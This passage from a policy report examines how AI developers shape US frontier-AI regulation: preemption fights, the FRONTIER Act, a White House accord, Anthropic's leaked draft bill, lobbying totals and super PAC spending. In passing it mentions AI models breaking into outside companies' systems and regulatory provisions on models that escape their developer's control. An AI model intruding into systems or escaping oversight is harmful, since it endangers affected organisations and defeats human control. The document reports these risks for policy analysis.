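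Most large developers wanted federal law to override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google asked for a national framework to replace state laws on frontier models. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to pass the proposed ban on state AI regulation.

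Anthropic opposed the ban on state AI laws. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article, according to Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He wanted a national transparency standard, CryptoSlate reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, but no federal law required them to.

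Amodei's critics thought this understated what states would do. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, quoted in Reason, wrote that leading state proposals included audits and even criminal penalties, so the real alternative to a light federal rule was "intrusive state regimes". Chilson was right that states would go beyond transparency, since Illinois required annual audits a year later, but that doesn't settle whether such requirements are bad.

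Anthropic's opposition probably made little difference to the vote, because 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general had also objected to the ban. But several of the richest companies in the world wanted the ban and lost, which is evidence against the view that Congress gives AI companies whatever they request.

Supporters tried to add an override to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. LawAI concluded that another attempt would need to come with substantive federal rules. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Republicans had to win over seven Democrats.

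President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. The White House (2026) followed with a national policy framework, which Congress has not enacted.

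Looking at the history of other technologies, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that major federal laws overriding the states have typically been bipartisan. They tend to pass when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule, and before state regulation has become deeply entrenched. Differences between state laws have not usually been enough on their own to get such a law passed.

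By mid-2026 those conditions were closer to being met. Three states had similar laws, and Massachusetts was considering a much stricter one. Developers therefore had a reason to accept federal duties that they might have fought in 2025, and supporters of regulation had something to offer in return.

### The proposals of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a trade in June. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden some state laws for three years and created federal duties for frontier developers. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a section-by-section reading of the text, judged it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

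The draft shows how a state law can shape a federal one. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 and greatly expanded the Illinois idea of independent audits. This fits Amodei's view that modest laws lead to stronger ones. Companies might also welcome the draft because it would have replaced the state laws it borrowed from.

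OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals that month, eight days apart. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block a model's release. Anthropic proposed testing similar to aircraft certification, with the government able to block or reverse a release if the model failed.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would also have required developers to protect their model weights and hire at least one independent evaluator. Fines would have depended on a company's worldwide revenue and risen with each violation, Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic cited its own Mythos Preview model as evidence of the danger. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the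 power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework also criticised the White House's campaign against state laws.

Around the same time, the federal government acted against another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, although Congress had passed no law setting out when the government could halt a frontier model. LawAI said the incident showed the need to handle national security risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". It still advised Congress not to pass the Obernolte–Trahan draft as written, and wanted a narrower override of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

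Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from the same event. He thinks the government showed that it could take a model down first and argue about it later, but that its improvised approach damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He wants the government to have a formal power to do this, with a quick court challenge afterwards. Both readings support a new law, but they differ on who should have to act first when a model looks dangerous.

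In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on their draft. It was then the main AI safety bill before Congress.

### The White House accord

After a summer in which AI models broke into outside companies' systems, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.)

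Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems they were not meant to enter.
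2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way. The design is sensible, because an engineer who wants to release a model should not be the only person deciding whether it is safe. But the accord creates no legal requirement or penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

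The Biden administration had obtained a similar agreement in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, including outside security testing before release, protection for unreleased model weights, public reports on what models could do, and ways to identify AI-generated images and audio. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. Of the six signatories in 2026, only xAI had not signed in 2023.

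The White House accord covers how a company should supervise itself in more detail than the 2023 promises did. It applies to training as well as release, and it gives the board a specific role. Auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board. The 2023 promises were more useful to outsiders because they included public reporting. An independent committee can overrule a reckless executive, but its members still have duties to the shareholders.

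Developers' voluntary promises were followed by a legal duty that lasted only until a new president took office. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety test results to the government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Congress never wrote the requirement into law, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Amodei and his critic David Sacks described the 2026 accord very differently. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu interprets as declaring the job done. The text is compatible with both views, since it says that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense and that the companies will follow them regardless.

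Yew and Judge's theory predicts that governments will accept voluntary safety work in place of law, and Sacks's response comes close to that. The accord probably did not cause the government's reluctance, since Trump had resisted new safety rules before anyone signed it, but it gave him something to cite in its defense. In November Amodei cited the two-page accord as support for extending embedded evaluators across the industry, so both sides are still using it to argue for opposite policies.

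### The leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text last edited on the day Amodei signed the accord. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section, three alternative titles, and fine amounts left blank or in brackets.

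The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That matches the EU's threshold and is a tenth of California's. Like California's law, the draft also has a revenue test of $500 million. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and have outsiders evaluate their models every 180 days. That is about twice as often as the audits in Illinois, but less often than Massachusetts has proposed.

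Other parts of the draft are much weaker. The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. It mostly follows Hashim, with details from Rijo and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Stronger text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, with standards and licences | Required, but evaluators certify themselves | FRONTIER |
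| Blocking a dangerous model | Fewer obstacles | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | FRONTIER |
| State laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Overridden | Overridden | Neither |
| State action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not overridden | Overridden | FRONTIER |
| State child safety laws | Kept | Kept | Neither |
| Developers' security | Less thorough | Good provisions on security protocols | Anthropic |
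| Models that escape, and AI that automates AI research | Less thorough | Specific provisions for both | Anthropic |

As the last two rows show, Anthropic's text is better on security, on models that escape their developer's control and on the automation of AI research, but worse on who checks the developer and who can stop it. A frontier developer knows more than almost anyone else about the first three subjects. A legislator could have borrowed the provisions on those subjects and ignored the rest.

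### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

Under the draft, an evaluator would register with the Commerce Department and certify its own qualifications. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk covered by the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

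The rule on payment prevents outright bribes, but evaluators still have a reason to please developers. A developer needs an evaluation every 180 days and can choose a different evaluator each time, so an evaluator that reports an awkward finding gets its full fee but may lose the next contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

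Companies pay their own auditors in many industries, so payment by the developer isn't disqualifying. A licence that the auditor can lose, or a public body that checks its work, usually limits the damage. The draft provides no licence and, according to Hashim, doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. A simple alternative would be to collect a fee from developers and let the department assign the evaluator, so that developers could no longer choose the most lenient firm.

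### How the government could block a model

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic took these numbers from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and plan for. Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may act at all. A high threshold is more reasonable in SB 53, because it spares companies from writing plans for minor accidents. In the draft, it would stop the government from acting against a model that was likely to help someone kill 40 people.

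The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and objects that it does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

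A judge would hear about that harm anyway, because the department would have to describe it to make its case. The word "imminent" is the more serious problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause $200 billion of damage in the next month, and suspending it would cost $500 million. The expected damage is 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion, four times the cost of the suspension, so weighing the two would favour suspending the model. But a judge might first decide that a 1% chance is not an imminent risk, and so never weigh them.

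Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to want some protection, because if an official's word were enough to halt any model, a president could punish a company for its politics. The government had already moved against Fable 5. A court hearing is a normal safeguard against such abuse. Mowshowitz accepts that the danger is real but thinks Anthropic gave it too much weight. In a remark Hashim quotes, he says the company fears rules against itself more than it fears the government's inability to "enforce rules against everyone".

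The October draft also looks weaker than the framework Anthropic itself proposed in June. That framework would have let the government block or reverse a release when a model failed its tests. Under the draft, a failed test is not enough, and the department has to build a separate case from the evaluator's findings.

### What states could no longer do

The draft would stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation of frontier models. States could keep laws on subjects such as child safety, privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The FRONTIER Act would limit states in much the same way, so the two bills differ mainly in what the public would get in exchange.

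Anthropic's draft bill goes further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reports that it also bars any federal agency or official other than the Commerce Department from suspending one. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. If he is right, the bill would reduce the power to stop a dangerous model, even though it appears to create that power.

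Only Congress could update the federal rules, because Commerce could not define what counts as a safe model and states could not fill the gap. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Leaving this out is especially odd for Anthropic, because its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027, and Congress rarely revises a law that fast.

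### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's explanation changed as the criticism grew. At first a spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and that Congress should act on these "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny. A few days later Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, published a longer reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces with his own answers.

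Cimino called the draft a translation of the June framework for a small number of congressional offices, and conceded that parts of it needed work:

- On state laws, he said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override them only with a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The company would rewrite the clause to show that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.
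- On blocking, he said that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to guard against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government never uses the power.
- On the harm threshold, he said that it was probably time to reconsider the numbers.

The promised changes to the clause on state laws are specific enough for critics to check, but the other two are less so. Cimino also said that Anthropic wanted a court to act supported by an evaluator's assessment, but the draft makes the department prove its case separately. He said that the bill would leave the government's other national security powers in place, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that stops every other official from suspending a model.

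His comparison with workplace safety law doesn't help his argument much either. Mowshowitz points out that under that law a court can issue a temporary order before anyone notifies the employer. He adds that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. If so, it is better to suspend a safe model for a few weeks than to wait for proof that a model is dangerous.

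Critics have not fully answered one of Cimino's arguments, that some members of Congress are very reluctant to vote for any AI bill that does not also limit state or federal regulation. If their votes are necessary, a bill that does not override state laws will fail however good it is. But the FRONTIER Act had already included an override, along with licensed evaluators. Anthropic would need to show that the extra concessions in its draft would win votes that the FRONTIER Act could not.

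Amodei took responsibility in December. In the post that 华尔街见闻 reported, he said his staff had packaged the wording so that it looked like a finished proposal, and had made the override of state laws too broad. He had not read the wording, but said that if he had really been trying to pass a law, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress and probably published the text.

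This is plausible, given the blank sections, but it doesn't fit well with the company's first statement, in which it told Politico that Congress should act on the policies in the bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. However, congressional staff who received the draft in September could not have known that Amodei had not seen it, or that the company would later disown one of its main clauses.

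### What the draft means for the three positions

Supporters of the careful-developer view can point to Anthropic's access, since congressional offices asked it for the text, and to the expertise in the provisions on security and escaped models. But the draft exposes a weakness in their argument. Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence depends on its leaders' judgement, while most of a company's dealings with a legislature go through lawyers and lobbyists whose job is to protect it. Even a sincere chief executive can't apply his judgement to a text he hasn't read.

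Haste also does not explain why the errors mostly favoured Anthropic. The draft gave the regulator little discretion, as Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 would have done, and Amodei wrote most of those requests himself. The company may sincerely believe that agencies write bad technical rules, but that belief also serves its interests.

This episode is the weakening theory's clearest example so far of a developer campaigning for strict regulation in public while circulating something milder in private. The FRONTIER Act and the June framework are both available in writing for comparison. But the episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's second step for showing capture, because no policy changed. The bill had no sponsor, and within days of the leak, outside critics got Anthropic to promise a rewrite. An unleaked version might have had more effect, and confidential drafts are common in Washington,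 so the public usually cannot make this comparison.

Little in the draft supports the claim that Anthropic wants to shut out rivals. The revenue test would spare small companies the heaviest duties, and cheap evaluations would burden a mid-sized developer less than strict ones. Overriding state laws would help every company that operates nationally. Some who attacked Amodei in December said his real aim was to suppress open-weight models, and Sacks has warned, according to EconoTimes, that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more on smaller developers. Those concerns apply more to other rules Anthropic supports, such as embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development, than to this draft.

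### Where federal law stands

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other general law on frontier AI safety. Any bill it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce theirs.

They would do so in a new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses. That weakens the case for a compromise that overrides state laws in exchange for safety rules. Weinberg argues that Congress should set a floor for risks that cross state borders and let states go further, and that even the three-year override in the June draft was too long. But Trump, who has spent two years trying to limit state AI laws, would still have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each house voted to overrule him.

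Anthropic's position has become stricter since the leak. Amodei's November essay lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He calls it an early outline, so nobody can yet compare its wording with the draft's. He has said he will lobby in person for such rules, in Washington and in the states, in the coming months.

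## Lobbying and election spending and what they bought

If Amodei lobbies Congress in person, as he has promised, public records may barely show it. Federal law requires companies that lobby to report every quarter roughly how much they spent, which subjects and bills they worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. The reports list registered lobbyists, but an employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying doesn't have to register. The reports also omit which legislator a lobbyist met and what the company wanted.

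Each company reports one lobbying total for all subjects, so the totals don't show how much Anthropic or Meta spent on rules for frontier models. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). It was also fighting the Pentagon that year over military uses of its models. Meta's lobbyists cover content moderation, privacy and digital taxes (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

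Federal reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, which have written most of the American rules on frontier models. They exclude anything a company spent on SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois audit law, as well as Amodei's phone call to Newsom about SB 1047. They also exclude grants to think tanks and most advertising aimed at the public, such as the multimillion-dollar campaign for federal instead of state regulation described in Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Trade associations file their own reports, which don't show which member wanted a particular campaign.

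### Federal lobbying by company

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The table adds figures from news reports and campaign groups, in millions of dollars. A dash means none of these sources gives a separate figure.

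| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.21 | Under 1.44 | Under 3.53 | 1.6 | 1.97 | – |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.1 (Jan–Sep) | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, as the watchdog counts them | – | – | 4.7 (Jul–Sep) | – | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Meta | – | 18.8 (Jan–Sep) | 19.7 (Jan–Sep) | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | – | 11.0 (Jan–Sep) | 12.2 (Jan–Sep) | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
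| Microsoft | – | – | 2.0 (Jul–Sep) | 2.3 | 2.69 | – |

Some of these numbers are more certain than others. OpenAI's figures up to September 2025 come from PowerMap (2026), an unsigned web page. The limits for Anthropic are calculated. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that the company's spending rose every quarter through 2024 and reached $360,000 in early 2025, so the 2024 total must be below 4 × $360,000 = $1.44 million. Anthropic also spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta's and Google's 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates in Issue One (2025), and Microsoft's first-quarter figure is calculated from the half-year total of about $5 million in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

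The watchdog's totals don't match the companies' separate figures. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that Nvidia spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter, which brings the three companies' total to $4.42 million, not the watchdog's $6.1 million. The watchdog may have counted some fees twice, because a company's report includes what it paid outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income. Its growth rates are still useful if it counted the same way each time.

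Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending has grown quickly from almost nothing, while the older companies' spending has stayed much larger and roughly level. Meta spent about $19 million in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than in the same months of 2025. In the second quarter it spent nearly twice as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Google's parent company, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic early that year, more than one for every two members of Congress. Thirty of them worked for outside firms that represent at least two of the six companies.

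Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI that year. Many of the lobbyists' clients only use AI or sell equipment for it, so these totals are weak evidence of how much frontier developers lobby.

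### Two networks of super PACs

Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and non-profits, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investor Joe Lonsdale.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans' gift is about eleven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Because the Brockmans gave their own money, OpenAI can support an audit law in Illinois while its president pays for a campaign against state AI laws.

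The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. Leading the Future has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It borrowed this structure, and some of its staff, from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates of both parties and punish critics.

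Public First, a network launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future, also has an arm for each party. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with strong federal rules. Amodei gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network, on condition that the group does not spend the money on elections.

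The condition on Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is weaker than it sounds, because the gift frees other donors' money for campaigns if the group would have paid for policy education anyway. The condition does stop Anthropic from paying directly for an attack on a candidate, which would be more damaging because the company has to work with whoever wins.

Voters can't follow all of this money. By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but Citation Needed finds only $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings. Build American AI, the network's advertising group, doesn't have to name its donors and may account for part of the gap. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance law, has also filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging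 that the two party arms hid who received over 90% of their spending by sending it through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

The side that wants more regulation probably spent more on the 2026 elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by groups that favour regulation at $44.4 million and pro-industry spending at $27.9 million. Citation Needed gives a higher figure of $37.6 million for Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC, but this is still below $44.4 million. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was therefore wrong about super PACs when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", though his claim may describe lobbying.

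### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and ran for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total for both sides slightly lower, at $21.3 million. By that count, the race accounted for 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

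Bores came second to Micah Lasher, although Public First had spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future had spent opposing him. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not elect an opponent of regulation.

The network may have cared less about who won the seat than about warning other legislators. But a legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill could expect it to attract either $8 million of attack ads or $15 million of help.

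### The November elections

After the primaries, the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The table shows how some of the closer contests ended, with dollar amounts from Stan and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group allied with Leading the Future, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation.

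| Race | Spending | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost |
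| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Won |

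Smaller groups that favour regulation did best. Tomorrow Together, which also campaigns on data centres, won all six of its races. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates, all of whom lost.

Party explains much of this pattern. Democrats won both houses, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so a group that ignored AI and simply opposed vulnerable Republicans would also have done well in November. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans. Public First's losing candidate in Alabama was also a Republican, and it succeeded in Colorado by opposing a Republican.

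In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They think it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. Voters also rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, but someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without having an opinion on testing frontier models.

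### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs like to publish the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake claimed about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Fairshake had spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats in the general election would inflate its win rate in the same way.

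A low win rate can also mislead, because groups may spend most on the races they expect to be hardest. Suppose a super PAC backs ten candidates who each have a 30% chance of winning, and its advertising raises that to 40%. On average, it will lose six of the ten races, but its candidates will win four seats instead of three. Another super PAC that backs ten candidates who already have a 99% chance will win almost every race but have almost no effect on the results.

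Steven Levitt tried to get around this problem in a 1994 study of US House elections by comparing races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. This removes most of the differences in candidate quality, which otherwise get mixed up with the effect of money. He found that extra spending had an extremely small effect on the result. Spending could matter more in a primary, where voters know less about the candidates and can't choose by party, so the $8.1 million spent against Bores may have had more effect than it would have in a general election.

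OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may even have hurt the candidates who received it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns ran ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. One ad attacked Buckhout in North Carolina for her support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, calls this a winning message, but its count shows only that campaigns expected the message to work.

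### What lobbying buys

Research on lobbying in general offers little evidence that having more money is enough to win. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington for up to four years and found little relation between a side's resources and its success. Most issues had wealthy organisations on both sides, and the side defending the existing policy usually won.

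That advantage helps AI developers block new federal laws but hurts them when they try to override state laws. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, and a company that wants none only has to prevent a majority from forming. To override existing state laws, the same company has to win a vote, which the industry's lobbyists failed to do in 2025. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for", but Congress has not granted the industry's largest request, which was to override those state laws.

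Lobbying can be worth paying for even when its effect is small. The economist Karam Kang studied lobbying on energy bills in Congress in 2007 and 2008 and estimated that it changed a bill's chance of passing only very slightly. Yet the average return on the spending was over 130%, because so much money was at stake in each bill. Similarly, if an AI law would cost a developer $1 billion and lobbying makes it one percentage point less likely to pass, the expected saving is 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million. That is more than three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

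Lobbying totals have the same problem as election results, because companies spend more when they are in danger. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while it was in a dispute with the Trump administration that it had not wanted. Comparing its spending with its success in that period could wrongly suggest that lobbying makes the government more hostile.

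Money seems to buy meetings. In an experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the supporters were political donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times more likely to attend. The experiment measured access, not votes, but a developer needs access to supply wording or technical advice.

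Threats are harder to study because a legislator who drops a bill to avoid a super PAC's attack leaves no spending to count. Leading the Future was only four months old when Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act. Fear of an industry super PAC may have been part of her reason, though that is only one source's guess. If it is right, the Bores campaign might have had an effect before anyone voted, which a study of election results would miss.

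The credibility of such a threat depends on the results of the last election. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, and he won. White argues that Fairshake's hold on Congress depends on fear, and that legislators now have much less to fear. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method. It lost its largest competitive race in November and finished the year with just over $20 million in the bank.

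### Is money for regulation different?

Most survey respondents want stronger rules for AI, so a super PAC that helps to elect legislators who agree with them is a poor example of capture that weakens regulation. Public First also exists mainly because Leading the Future does. Without Public First, a legislator who sponsored a safety bill would have had little help against the industry's attacks.

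Both networks use the same method, however, and Campaign Legal Center treats their donors as one small group whose money drowns out ordinary voters. A legislator who owes their seat to Public First may listen more closely to Anthropic, including when Anthropic wants something that serves its own interests. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, for example, required outside evaluations but let developers choose the evaluators. Electing people who favour "AI safety" doesn't determine whether they would accept both provisions.

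The spending on Bores is some evidence against that suspicion. Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act in 2025, and a year later Public First, a network with Anthropic's backing, spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who wrote the act. A company that wanted only obedient legislators would have preferred someone else. But Anthropic's own gift was not for elections, so the choice of Bores is better evidence of Public First's preferences than of Anthropic's.

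The next Congress may be a harder test of Public First's spending, because some members will want licensed evaluators or a lower threshold for blocking a model than Anthropic has proposed. If Public First defends those members while Anthropic lobbies against their amendments, its spending will look like support for regulation in general. If it helps only members who accept Anthropic's wording, legislators should treat its money as they would any other company's.

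## Advisory posts, model testing and the technical knowledge governments receive

Developers usually defend their place in rule-making by citing their technical knowledge. To obtain that knowledge, governments have put executives on advisory boards, hired researchers from the companies, tested models before release and invited written evidence. These methods differ considerably in how much officials learn and how much they must rely on the companies to learn it.

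### Advisory boards

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. The 22 members included Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai, but no one from Meta or xAI. Thirteen members ran companies, six came from universities, think tanks and civil society groups, and three held public office.

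The board's main product was a voluntary framework that the department published that November. It divided responsibilities among cloud providers, model developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. One recommendation was that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, which the leading ones already said they did. The framework might have been useful to a water company that had never bought an AI system, but little in it required the knowledge of a frontier developer's chief executive.

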